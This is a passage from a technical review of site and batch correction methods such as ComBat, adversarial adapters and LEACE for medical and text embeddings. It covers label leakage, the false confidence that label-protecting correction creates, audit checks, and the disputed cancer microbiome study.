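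A classifier with accuracies of 90%, 88%, 84%, 76% and 50% at the five levels has an AUCC of 79.5. The score combines accuracy and stability, so a high value in one can hide a low value in the other. If a correction changed those accuracies to 80%, 80%, 79%, 78% and 74%, the AUCC would fall to 78.5. But the drop in accuracy between V = 0 and V = 1 would shrink from 40 points to 6, so the classifier would rely far less on the hospital.

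Across the 48 combinations of model, aggregator and data set, ComBat lowered the AUCC in 34 and raised it in 14. The average change was −0.63 points, but the data sets differed considerably:

| Data set | Task | Raised | Lowered | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | Cancer in lymph nodes | 9 | 3 | +1.59 | −2.13 to +7.84 |
| TCGA-NSCLC | Two types of lung cancer | 2 | 10 | −0.89 | −3.79 to +0.05 |
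| AI4SKIN | Benign or malignant skin tumours | 2 | 10 | −0.93 | −2.96 to +0.35 |
| TCGA-BRCA | Two types of breast cancer | 1 | 11 | −2.30 | −8.48 to +0.98 |

In the breast data, ComBat did the most damage to the models that needed correction least. CONCH and KEEP, which were trained on text as well as images, stayed accurate even at high values of V. ComBat lowered their AUCC by an average of 5.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the other four models. KEEP with ABMIL had the largest drop, from 85.7 to 77.2. ComBat plausibly removed useful variation from these models' embeddings, in which hospital differences were doing little harm.

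Carretero and colleagues do not state whether they gave ComBat the diagnoses or which slides they fitted it to, and both choices could affect accuracy. Each of the four full data sets is nearly balanced, so fitting ComBat to all the slides would remove little of the disease signal. Fitting it to each confounded training set without the diagnoses would remove about a quarter of the difference between diagnoses at V = 0.5 and all of it at V = 1. Accuracy would then fall even if ComBat removed the site shifts perfectly.

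The smaller changes may also be noise. The breast data include only 39 slides of the rarer cancer, lobular carcinoma, with at most 21 from either hospital. At V = 1, all the lobular training slides come from one hospital, and setting aside a fifth for testing leaves about 17. Carretero and colleagues acknowledge that their design limited the number of training slides and covered only two hospitals and two diagnoses at a time.

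On average, the choice of aggregator mattered more than ComBat did. Without correction, ABMIL had a higher AUCC than TransMIL for five of the six models, and its average over all six was 1.18 points higher. An auditor therefore has to test the whole classifier, not just the foundation model's embeddings.

### Adapters that hide the hospital

The earlier probe results from Kömen and colleagues show that stain normalisation, the usual correction in pathology, leaves most of the site signal in place. Several teams have therefore tried training part of the model instead.

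Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small trainable network, or adapter, after a frozen foundation model. As in the adversarial training described earlier, the adapter learned to help a disease classifier and hinder a hospital classifier, but the adapter and hospital classifier learned in the same step instead of alternating. Training normally calculates how the error would change with each feature and adjusts the network to reduce the error. A gradient reversal layer between the adapter and the hospital classifier flips the sign of that calculation before it reaches the adapter, so the same step improves the hospital classifier and adjusts the adapter to make the classifier's task harder.

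Zhang tested this on 80 breast cancer slides from four hospitals, all from White women aged 60 to 79, to limit differences between patients. For UNI2-h, accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 79% to 19% (guessing would give about 25%), while accuracy at identifying the cancer type stayed at 92%. Phikon-v2 kept more of the hospital signal, with hospital accuracy falling from 92% to 48%.

These figures from Zhang's *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) probably overstate how much information the adapter removed. The paper does not describe training a new classifier to predict the hospital from the finished features, so the result may only show that the classifier used during training could no longer identify the hospital. All four hospitals also contributed training slides, so the experiment did not test a new hospital. The paper reports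 that disease classification held steady or improved, particularly on data from outside the training hospitals.

*Harnessing Adversarial Distillation to Customise Debiased, Disease-Specific Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant that first trains a network to recognise sites and then freezes it. A smaller model then learns from several pathology foundation models while a gradient reversal layer pushes its features away from those of the site network. Freezing the site network makes training simpler, but the network can't adapt if the smaller model encodes the site in some other way.

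### Training on two scans of the same slide

The strongest evidence of reduced reliance comes from Oslo University Hospital. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, left eight foundation models unchanged and altered only how they trained the classifiers built on them. Most of the training slides had scans from two machines, which the team aligned so that each patch had a partner showing the same tissue. They minimised

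prediction loss + *w* × (patch loss + score loss)

The patch loss is small when the two versions of a patch have similar features and patches from different patients have different ones. Without the second condition, the network could minimize the loss by giving every patch the same features. The score loss is the squared difference between the final predictions for the two scans. Without it, a later layer could amplify a small remaining difference between the scanners. Once trained, the classifier needs only one scan per patient.

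In the main test, the classifiers predicted survival for colorectal cancer patients from a trial that had contributed no training data. Most patients had one tissue section scanned on five machines in Norway, and some had a second section that a British laboratory had stained and scanned. Three of the five Norwegian machines supplied no training images, though Henriksen and colleagues used images from all five to tune the method. With ordinary training, the classifiers gave two images of the same patient the same predicted outcome 90–93% of the time for six of the foundation models, and about 80% for the worst model. With the extra losses, agreement exceeded 95% for those six models and rose for the other two. Survival predictions were about as accurate as before or better.

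The gain in accuracy was clearer on a second task, predicting whether an early cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The test patients came from 21 Dutch hospitals. For classifiers built on Virchow2, agreement rose from 83% to 97% and the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73. The laboratory in Oslo had scanned all of these slides on the two machines used for training, so the result applies to new hospitals but not to new scanners.

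The classifiers became more consistent even though the scanner remained easy to identify from their input features. A linear classifier trained on slides from one trial identified the scanner for at least 98.6% of images from another trial, whichever foundation model supplied the features. Henriksen and colleagues left those features unchanged, and their classifiers learned to rely less on the scanner information in them.

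A model that gave every patient the same score would be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone is not enough. As Henriksen and colleagues raised the weight *w*, the predictions kept getting more consistent, but beyond some point they became less accurate. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the foundation model and the task, so each new classifier needs its own tuning data. Scanning every training slide twice is also expensive.

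### Changing the foundation model

Filiot and colleagues instead fine-tuned ten foundation models, raising the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The models lost little useful information when the site signal was removed. Their average score on 63 whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and every model improved. Eight of the ten also improved on a separate benchmark of single-patch tasks. None of the five Dutch hospitals in the index's lymph-node data had contributed to the fine-tuning.

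Their analysis of one model, H-Optimus-0, helps explain what corrections like ComBat may miss. When they plotted embeddings of the same tissue from several scanners, the clouds of points had similar shapes and seemed only to have shifted, as ComBat assumes. They then used features from each layer to search for the same piece of tissue across scanners. In the original model, the search worked well only with the last few layers. After fine-tuning, it worked equally well about eight layers earlier and better at the final layer.

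Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting only the final embeddings can reduce the scanner effect but does not go deep enough to remove it. Their experiment shows where the fine-tuned network becomes less sensitive to the scanner, but not how well correcting the final embeddings would have worked, because they didn't test that.

In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) adjusted the network's weights using a small set of trainable parameters while strongly altering the training images. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information afterwards, but said only that the features "may" be more robust.

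*fmMAP* (Nguyen and Ho, 2026) used tissue labels to transform the models' embeddings without changing the networks. This made site prediction less accurate, raised the robustness index for all eight models tested, and gave more than 96% balanced accuracy at classifying tissue. But a transformation fitted with labels pulls samples of the same class together, which raises the index almost automatically for the samples used in the fitting. A real improvement can therefore be shown only on samples left out of the fitting.

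Most of these evaluations come from the methods' own developers, and few measured more than one or two of the outcomes that matter:

| Correction | Who evaluated it | Site information | Accuracy at new sites | Reliance on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComBat, brain scans | Tao and colleagues, who did not develop it | Much lower for linear classifiers; often still high for kernel ones | No test | No test |
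| ComBat, pathology | Carretero and colleagues, who did not develop it | No test after correction | No test | Mixed results, in a score that also counts accuracy |
| CovBat | Its developers | Scanner manufacturer no longer detectable by a random forest | No test | No test |
| Adversarial adapter | Its developer | Near chance for several models, against the training opponent | Steady or better in the 2026 study | No direct test |
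| Losses on paired scans | Their developers | Unchanged in the foundation model's features | Similar or better | Clearly lower across scanners and laboratories |
| Robust fine-tuning | Its developers, on public benchmarks | Weaker relative to biology | No direct test | No direct test |

### Removing the source from text embeddings

Text is a useful comparison because researchers can measure an embedding's site information and its usefulness separately on the same documents. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), who include one of LEACE's developers, used LEACE to remove information about a document's language or source from its embedding. In one test, they used a German summary of a Swiss court case to search for its Italian version, or the reverse. With one language model's embeddings, the correct document came first 18% of the time before the correction and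 83% afterwards.

In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Gao and colleagues (2026) also measured how much information about the source remained. The table gives the AUC of a linear classifier and a small neural network at recognising the source, and how often the search put a matching document in its top ten results. The Swiss summaries were in three languages, and the summaries of US Supreme Court cases came from three publishers.

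| Documents and correction | Source, linear | Source, neural network | Match in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss, none | 0.999 | 0.999 | 49% |
| Swiss, LEACE | 0.577 | 0.923 | 97% |
| Swiss, leading components deleted | 0.600 | 0.817 | 88% |
| US, none | 0.999 | 0.999 | 63% |
| US, LEACE | 0.615 | 0.880 | 80% |
| US, leading components deleted | 0.677 | 0.756 | 77% |

LEACE gave the best search results even though a neural network could still easily identify the source. Deleting about 22 principal components made the source harder for the network to identify but gave worse search results than LEACE. The search ranks documents by the angle between their embeddings, and a constant difference between languages had pushed matching documents apart. Removing that difference was enough, because the search doesn't involve learning to identify the language from subtler patterns.

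A diagnostic classifier trained on confounded data learns from such patterns if they help predict the label. Kiepura and colleagues did not study cases where the source correlates with the content, which is the usual problem in medical data.

They also tested LEACE for cases where nobody recorded the source. They grouped the embeddings into clusters and gave LEACE the cluster numbers in place of the true sources. For the Swiss summaries, the clusters matched the languages so well that the results were the same as with the true labels. For the US summaries, the outcome depended on the language model. With one model, the linear AUC fell to 0.70. With another, the clusters were almost unrelated to the publisher, and the AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95.

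## How correction that protects the label creates false confidence

Many analysts give ComBat the labels so that it does not shrink the difference between label groups. The estimated difference is then right on average, but a later analysis of the corrected data makes it look more certain than it is.

### An error that a whole hospital shares

Suppose that, for the same 1,200 patients from hospitals A and B, a feature has nothing to do with the disease and the two machines are identical. The estimated difference between the hospitals will still not be exactly zero, because it comes from a limited number of patients. If A appears to read 0.1 higher, subtracting this difference lowers the feature by 0.1 for all 600 of A's patients. A has five sixths of the diseased patients and one sixth of the healthy ones, so the correction lowers the diseased average by 0.1 × (5/6 − 1/6) = 0.067 relative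 to the healthy average.

Nygaard and colleagues showed that protecting the label during correction creates false confidence whenever the design is unbalanced. Any error in a site's estimated shift moves all of that site's samples together, which creates a false difference between the labels. If the correction removes only shifts, the estimated label difference is the same as in a one-step analysis. But the one-step analysis includes the uncertainty about the site shift, while a later test on corrected data omits it because the test treats the samples as independent.

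### The effective sample size

Let σ² be the variance of the feature among patients with the same diagnosis at the same hospital. Hospital A compares 500 diseased patients with 100 healthy ones, so its estimate of the label difference has a variance of σ² × (1/500 + 1/100) = 0.012σ². Hospital B's estimate has the same variance, so the average of the two estimates has a variance of 0.006σ². This is 1.8 times the variance used in a test that treats the corrected data as 600 diseased and 600 healthy patients, which is σ² × (1/600 + 1/600) = 0.0033σ².

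The same calculation works for any number of sites. If site *s* has *n*ₛ samples, of which a share *p*ₛ are diseased, its own comparison has a variance of σ² / (*n*ₛ*p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ)). Combining the sites, with more weight for the more precise ones, gives a variance of σ²/ν, where

ν = sum over sites of *n*ₛ*p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ)

The later test ignores the sites and assumes σ²/ν₀, where ν₀ = *N* × *p*(1 − *p*) and *p* is the overall share of diseased people. The total variation in the labels is the variation within sites plus the variation between them:

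*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) = ν + sum over sites of *n*ₛ(*p*ₛ − *p*)²

Dividing by the left-hand side turns the last term into V², as in the formula for mean-centring. So ν/ν₀ = 1 − V², and

true variance / assumed variance = 1 / (1 − V²)

With V = 2/3 this is 1.8. The later test counts all 1,200 patients, not the effective 667 calculated earlier.

A 5% test rejects when the estimate is more than 1.96 assumed standard errors from zero. In the example, that is only 1.96 / √1.8 = 1.46 true standard errors, and chance alone exceeds it about 14% of the time. Strict thresholds suffer more, which matters for anyone testing thousands of features:

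| V | True variance / assumed variance | False positives at the 5% level | False positives at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 0.67 | 1.8 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 39% | 15% |

More patients do not help, because the factor depends only on V. Twelve patients in the same proportions would also give 1.8. ComBat's shrinkage can reduce the problem when sites hardly differ, because it then makes only small adjustments. When the shifts vary from gene to gene and the sites are large, there is little shrinkage and the full factor applies.

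### Random numbers and a drug comparison

Nygaard and colleagues took the worked example from the user guide for sva, the software package that contains ComBat. They replaced the gene measurements with random numbers but kept the batches and study groups and otherwise followed the instructions. This produced far too many small p-values. They then simulated 12, 120 and 1,200 samples with the same 5:1 and 1:5 proportions as hospitals A and B, adding batch effects to a tenth of 20,000 genes. The excess of small p-values remained at every sample size.

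Nygaard and colleagues' main example with real data compared Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis, with a generic version. The original team had treated cells with one drug or the other and measured gene activity on 17 chips of six samples each. The data included 34 Copaxone samples and 11 generic ones, and several chips held only one of the two drugs. Nygaard and colleagues corrected the data with ComBat, telling it which treatment each sample had received, and found 2,011 genes that differed, at a threshold meant to keep false findings to 5% of the list. When they left the data uncorrected and included the chip in the model, they found 11 genes.

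The original team had prepared the data differently, entering the two strips on each sample's chip as separate observations. This choice strongly affects the results with or without ComBat. In *Letter to the Editor response*, Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind (2016) accepted that ComBat can overstate significance but objected to the figure of 11. They found 1,474 differences when they kept both strips, modelled the correlation between them and included the chip in the model.

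That result shows how sensitive the count is, but it does not justify the two-step analysis. Every sample has two strips, so averaging them should lose very little information about differences between samples. Lost power alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fall from 1,474 to 11. The number of real differences between the drugs remains uncertain.

Counts of significant genes can also exaggerate a small problem. In a second data set, from the original ComBat paper, Nygaard and colleagues found 1,003 significant results after using ComBat and 377 when they included batch in the model instead. The design was only slightly unbalanced (V is about 0.23, which gives a factor of 1.06), and the p-values as a whole shifted only a little.

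For an analyst who has only corrected data, they suggest computing ν₀/ν from the table of sites and labels, and distrusting the p-values if the ratio is well above 1. Another option is to repeat the test on a random subset containing a fraction 1 − V² of the samples and see which findings persist. Researchers still use the two-step approach. *Integrative Transcriptomics Uncovers IFN-β Signature and IFITM3 as Putative Molecular Mediator* (2026), another multiple sclerosis study, included treatment as a covariate in ComBat and then fitted its models to the corrected data. How much this affected its p-values depends on how evenly treated and untreated patients were spread across the data sets.

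### Simulated methylation studies

DNA methylation is a chemical marking of DNA that helps control gene activity. Arrays measure it at up to 850,000 positions. Each chip holds eight samples, so even a small study has many batches. In *Simulating ComBat*, Zindler, Frieling and colleagues (2020) generated random data for 758,289 positions and ran them through ChAMP, a program that automatically passes the study group to ComBat. They corrected for the chip and for each sample's row on it.

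With 48 samples and no real differences of any kind, running ComBat with the study group included produced an average of 109,097 false findings in an unbalanced layout, compared with about 5,600 in a random layout and about 3,200 in a balanced one. Withholding the study group from ComBat nearly eliminated the false findings, but it made the p-values in the unbalanced layout too large, so real differences would have been harder to find.

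V is 0 in the balanced layout, so it can't explain the false findings there. With 48 samples in two groups, there are 46 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. Estimating the effects of six chips and eight rows uses 12 of them, leaving 34. A later test that doesn't account for this overstates its statistic by a factor of 46/34, or 1.35. Zindler and colleagues measured a factor of 1.72, so the lost degrees of freedom explain part of the excess.

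Increasing the sample size from 48 to 768 removed the false findings in the balanced layout and left 118 in the random one, but raised them from about 156,000 to 518,000 in the unbalanced layout. A constant V would have kept the inflation steady, so the larger unbalanced layouts were probably more unbalanced. Zindler and colleagues advise against any layout that is not random, including balanced ones, which is hard to reconcile with their own counts.

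The most persuasive result from Zindler and colleagues uses the design of a real pilot study of 30 samples. Price and Robinson (2018), in *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned*, reported 9,612 and 19,214 significant positions after applying ComBat to this unbalanced design. Zindler and colleagues put random numbers through the same design and correction and got averages of 11,271 and 23,477. The design and correction were therefore enough to produce all the findings. None of the 54 papers they reviewed that had used ComBat on DNA methylation arrays described its design and correction fully enough for anyone to repeat this test.

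### Carrying the correlation into the later analysis

Li and colleagues propose a repair called ComBat+Cor. It corrects the data as usual, then uses the table of sites and labels to calculate the correlations that the correction has introduced between samples. The final analysis uses generalised least squares, a form of regression that allows for known correlations between samples. The regression cannot use these correlations directly because the correction has removed some directions of variation entirely, so the method adds a small amount of artificial noise to those directions.

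They simulated 20,000 genes using the design of the bladder cancer study described at the start. For that design, 1/(1 − V²) is 1.9, which predicts about 16% false positives at the 5% level. ComBat produced 14.6% when batches differed only in their shifts, and 18.3% when they also differed slightly in scale. The repair brought the second rate down to 4.8%. ComBat alone listed 3,264 genes as significant, of which 1,286 were false positives. The repaired analysis listed 2,001, of which 75 were false positives, but it missed 74 of the 2,000 real differences, compared with 22 for ComBat alone.

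In Li and colleagues' own run of the drug comparison, the repair reduced the number of genes found after ComBat from 1,928 to zero. But the repair is sensitive to the amount of artificial noise, and it becomes too cautious when batches differ greatly in scale. In that case the false-positive rate fell to 0.6%, and Li and colleagues recommend ordinary ComBat instead. They leave the effect on classifiers for future research.

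### Leakage when correction comes before splitting

For a diagnostic model, a correction that uses the labels can pass test answers to the model. ComBat's last step amounts to

corrected value = group average + (measurement − site shift − group average) / site scale

where "group" means patients with the same label. Suppose the site scale is 2 and the group averages are 1 for diseased people and 0 for healthy ones. Two patients whose measurements are both 1 after subtracting the site shift get corrected values of 1 if diseased and 0.5 if healthy. Their scans may be identical, but the diagnosis is now part of the data. A classifier can add up such differences over thousands of features.

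Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured the effect on brain scans and intensive-care records. They chose patients so that site and label were strongly associated. For the age task, for example, each of four collections supplied a different age range. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the score expected from site alone, calculated from patient counts.

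| Task | No correction | Labels used, whole data set corrected | Labels used, correction fitted to training data | No labels used | Site alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (average error in years) | 6.20 | 3.82 | 4.28 | 15.93 | about 3.5 |
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Dementia or mild impairment (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Death in hospital from sepsis (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

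Correcting with labels appeared to help in three of the four tasks, and fitting the correction to the training data alone removed little of the gain. But the formula still needs each test patient's label, so label information still leaks into the corrected test data. Without labels, the correction removed most of the useful signal, and the age model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. When Nieto and colleagues balanced the labels across sites, all the versions performed about equally well, including the uncorrected one.

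A correction that never receives the labels can also leak. *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification* (Serra, Mainas and colleagues, 2023) compared brain scans of autistic people and controls. It estimated the site effects from controls only and used those estimates to correct everyone's scans. Before correction, a classifier could tell two sites apart with a median AUC of at least 0.98. Fitting the correction to all the controls reduced this to between 0.41 and 0.53, which made the site signal appear to be gone. When the correction was fitted only to controls in the training set, the AUC was still 0.63 to 0.68.

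The autism classifier also scored best when the correction had used all the controls. With the stricter method, it did about as well as with no correction. Sample size does not explain the gap, because the advantage remained when Serra and colleagues fitted the leaky version to a random four fifths of the controls. Fitting the correction only to controls uses the diagnosis, because test controls, unlike test patients, help set the correction.

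Leakage can also be slight. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, predicted age from the cortical thickness of 1,740 healthy people at 36 sites. The average error was 7.35 years when they corrected all the data first and 7.55 when they fitted the correction inside each training set. In simulations, the gap grew as the sites got smaller. But both versions of the correction used each test person's age as a known characteristic, so the comparison measures only the leak from fitting the correction on test data, not the leak from using the age being predicted.

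### A new patient has no label

The correction formula requires a diagnosis, which a hospital doesn't yet have for a new patient. PrettYharmonize, a method from Nieto and colleagues, therefore corrects each new patient's data once as if the patient were diseased and once as if healthy. It makes a prediction from each version, and a second model combines the two predictions. On four simulated data sets in which only the site predicted the label, the method cut accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, where 50% was ideal.

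On the real data, it did about as well as the leaky versions, with an age error of 4.12 years. On sepsis it did better, with an AUC of 0.86. These scores do not show that it detects the disease, because site and label were associated in the same way in the test patients as in the training patients, and predicting from site alone would have scored higher. A test set with balanced sites would have been more informative.

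If the correction removes only shifts, the site scale is 1 and the group average cancels out of the formula. The analyst then needs labels to fit the correction but not to apply it, so the correction works for new patients at a known hospital. But the shared error remains, and it can make the results misleading even when the test uses a proper split.

Suppose 1,000 independent features are pure noise, unrelated to hospital or disease. An analyst fits a shift-only correction, without shrinkage, to the 1,200 patients and their labels, then trains a classifier that assigns each new patient to the group with the closer average. Accuracy on new patients from A and B, in the same proportions, should be 50%, but the expected accuracy is about 70%. The correction subtracts the same chance pattern from every new patient at A, which makes them recognisable as coming from A. The errors in the site and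 label estimates are linked, so subtracting this pattern tends to move those patients towards the group the classifier labels diseased. With balanced hospitals, or a correction that centres each site without using the labels, the link disappears and accuracy returns to 50%.

### Checking with random features

The noise example can also be used to test any pipeline. The auditor keeps every patient's site and label, replaces the features with random numbers, and reruns everything from the correction to the final score many times. About 5% of the p-values should fall below 0.05, and a classifier should do no better than chance. For hospitals A and B, about 14% of the p-values would fall below 0.05, and the classifier would score about 70%. A cruder version of the test uses features that are zero for everyone.

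The check is worth repeating with a random shift added to each feature at each site. Without these shifts, ComBat's shrinkage cancels most of its adjustments, so a flawed pipeline may pass. In Li and colleagues' simulations, ComBat's false positive rate was 5.6% without batch effects, which is close to the correct rate, and 14.6% when the batches had small shifts.

Random features reveal signals that the pipeline creates, but not site signals that the pipeline fails to remove from real images. Independent random numbers also lack the correlations between real features, a limit Zindler and colleagues acknowledge in their simulations. And if the same patient appears in both the training and test sets, fresh random numbers will hide the duplication.

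### Checking with permuted labels

The other check keeps the real features and shuffles the labels within each hospital. A still has 500 "diseased" patients and B 100, but the labels no longer have anything to do with disease. Shuffling across all the patients would bring V close to zero and remove the problem. Marzi and colleagues used a similar restriction when they tested for a remaining site signal. Age differed between their sites, so they shuffled the site names only among people of similar age.

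The auditor has to rerun the correction after every shuffle, using the shuffled labels. If the auditor corrects the data once with the true labels and then shuffles the labels only for the classifier, the leaked information won't match the shuffled labels, and a leaky pipeline will appear to have no leak.

With hospitals A and B, the auditor should calculate the AUC within each hospital as well as the overall accuracy. An AUC consistently above 0.5 within a hospital means test labels are leaking or the same patients appear in both the training and test sets. If the AUC is 0.5 within both hospitals but overall accuracy is above 50%, the classifier is detecting the hospital, from a site signal that the correction either missed or created. The random features can help distinguish a missed signal from a created one.

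Shuffling the labels cannot show whether the correction preserves a real disease signal. Site A has a larger share of sick patients, and when the labels are shuffled, the correction removes the effect of that difference as part of the site shift. The check also misses any leak that happened before the shuffling, such as choosing features using the true labels of all 1,200 patients.

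## The cancer microbiome study whose batch correction was disputed

Most of the leaks in the last section came from corrections that were given the labels. In a long dispute over microbes in tumours, the correction was apparently not given them, yet a classifier could use the corrected data to recognise cancers from microbes that had no reads in any sample.

### Microbial signatures for 32 cancers

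A laboratory that sequences a tumour also sequences any bacteria and viruses in the sample. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for these microbes in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the archive whose tissue slides carry a clear hospital signal. They took the sequence fragments, or reads, that did not match the human genome and used a program called Kraken to look for exact matches of at least 31 letters in about 60,000 microbial genomes. After quality checks, they had counts for 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in 17,625 samples.

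Several centres had sequenced the samples, so the team corrected the counts with a two-step method called Voom-SNM. Voom, which was designed for gene activity data, scales each count by the sample's total and takes the logarithm. Supervised normalisation (SNM) then removes variation linked to recorded technical factors, including the sequencing centre and the hospital that supplied the tissue.

The team trained classifiers on the corrected counts and reported a distinctive microbial signature for 32 of 33 cancer types. Most of the classifiers were 95–100% accurate. The team also found signatures in patients' blood. In a separate test, it used only microbial genetic material in blood plasma to distinguish 69 healthy people from 100 patients with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma. The study was key to the founding of the company Micronoma and had 610 citations by June 2024, according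 to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024).

### Human reads counted as bacteria

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, objected to both the counts and the batch correction. They began with the counts because some classifiers relied on organisms known only from the sea, plants or extreme environments.

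Software that matches reads to the human genome misses some human reads, so the reads left over from a tumour are not all microbial. Gihawi and colleagues matched the leftover reads from 1,255 samples of bladder, head and neck, and breast cancer against a newer, complete human genome. On average, each sample still contained between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads. Kraken could assign these reads to microbes because its database left out the human genome and included unfinished bacterial genomes, some of which contain stretches of human DNA by mistake.

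The table compares the average number of reads per sample in 156 bladder cancer samples for the three genera with the highest original counts.

| Genus | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

Gihawi and colleagues traced the error in one bladder tumour. They compared its leftover reads with every *Streptococcus* genome available in 2016 and got 1.43 million matches, but 98.1% of the matching reads also matched the human genome. When they added the human genome to Kraken's database, the *Streptococcus* count fell to 10,792.

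The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They found human sequence in only 0.97% of the genomes in their database. Within single sequencing centres, their classifiers worked about as well after they removed the 145 affected genera. They attributed the lower counts to the newer human genome, which was not available during the original work.

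That may excuse the error, but the counts are still unreliable. When Sepich-Poore and colleagues added the newer human genome to their own filtering, the number of reads classified as microbial fell about 25-fold on average, even with the critics' database. Reads removed at this step because they match the human genome are probably human.

A small share of faulty genomes can also greatly distort results. In *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a tumour sample in which another study counted 54,641 reads of a skin fungus. Nearly all of them matched two short stretches of the fungal genome, 897 and 557 letters long, that turned out to be human DNA.

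### A signal in a virus with no reads

The second objection concerned the batch correction. Before the correction, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads assigned to *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, and that sample had two. After the correction, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, had the value 3.078874655 for this virus. Only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower.

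Labeling every sample at or below this value as adrenal cancer would therefore catch 90% of the adrenal cancers and mislabel about 0.4% of the other samples. In the version of the data with the strictest removal of contaminants, the adrenal cancer classifier gave this virus more weight than any other feature.

The head and neck cancer data had a similar problem. None of the 906 samples contained reads of *Mulikevirus*, yet after the correction, the 70 normal tissue samples had lower values than nearly all of the 693 tumours, and 61 of the 70 had one of just three values. *Mulikevirus* had the highest weight in the classifier that separated tumour from normal tissue.

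### The all-zero test

These features might have been rare accidents among hundreds of sound ones, so Gihawi and colleagues tested whether empty features alone could identify cancers:

1. They kept only genera found in fewer than 50 samples, then removed every sample in which any of those genera had a read. This left a table of 16,567 samples and 170 genera that contained nothing but zeros.
2. They kept the 66 genera that also appeared in the most strictly decontaminated data, and the 12,803 samples that came from primary tumours.
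3. They replaced each zero with the value that the original team's correction had given it.
4. They ran the original team's code to train a classifier for each of 32 cancer types against all the others.

Before step 3, every tumour had the same values, so no classifier could have told them apart. Afterwards, the classifiers recognised a median of 94% of tumours of their own type (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out a median of 90% of the rest (specificity). For 14 of the 32 types, the AUC was at least as high as in the original study.

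A classifier with a specificity of 0.90 would still be a poor diagnostic test. For a cancer that accounts for 400 of the 12,803 tumours, it would correctly detect 376 and wrongly flag about 1,240 others. But even this modest accuracy needs an explanation, because the columns held no reads.

The test shows that the information about cancer type did not come from the reads of those 66 genera. It could have come from the other genera in the same sample, the technical factors supplied to the correction, or the cancer type itself, but the test does not identify the source. Gihawi and colleagues concluded that the normalisation had added information about the tumour type to the data, but said they did not know exactly where it had gone wrong.

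### The reply on the correction

Sepich-Poore and colleagues answered that the correction had not used cancer type as an input. They then compared classifiers trained on raw and corrected data within each of seven sequencing centres, using samples from a single sequencing platform. They reasoned that the classifiers trained on raw data should do worse if the correction had created the signal. The AUCs were equivalent in every comparison, and the two sets of classifiers relied on significantly similar lists of genera.

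They also tried ConQuR, a correction method published in 2022 for microbiome data, and got equivalent results. For that comparison they used only 184 genera that an independent study had found in tumours after using 811 experimental controls to check for contamination.

The comparison within centres is good evidence that the raw counts already differed between cancers, because the correction had not been applied to them. But it does not explain the all-zero result. The classifiers in the comparison could use all the genera, so those trained on corrected data may have matched the others without using the empty ones. A more direct test would use only the 66 empty genera within each centre. Classifiers trained on the raw data would have to score exactly 0.5, so any higher score with the corrected data would be due to the correction.

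The comparison also holds the centre fixed, so it can't detect information that comes from differences between centres. The original classifiers used samples from all the centres together. Zhu and colleagues point out that ten cancer types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina's sequencing centre, while Washington University's centre had only four types, so any trace of the centre in the data narrows down the cancer type.

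Sepich-Poore and colleagues acknowledged that cancer types were unevenly spread across sequencing centres and hospitals, and that correcting for these factors could in theory have indirectly added information about cancer type to the data. They considered the effect minimal because raw and corrected data gave similar performance within centres. That argument fails for the sequencing centre, because all the samples in each comparison came from the same centre.

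A signal in the raw counts may itself be an artefact. Each tissue has its own set of active genes, so the human RNA that the filter misses will differ between cancers. A classifier could then identify the tissue from human reads mislabelled as bacterial. Sequencing settings may contribute too, because shorter reads are harder to assign correctly. In the samples that Gihawi and colleagues reanalysed, reads averaged 67 letters for bladder cancer, 83 for head and neck cancer and 98 for breast cancer.

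Independent measurements also cast doubt on the raw counts. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance*, a study of head and neck cancer, compared bacterial abundances estimated from the archive with those from an earlier study of mouth tumours. The earlier study had identified bacteria by sequencing a gene they all share, a standard method. Abundances from the method of Poore and colleagues had almost no correlation with these measurements (−0.03), while those from another program, PathSeq, had a correlation of 0.73.

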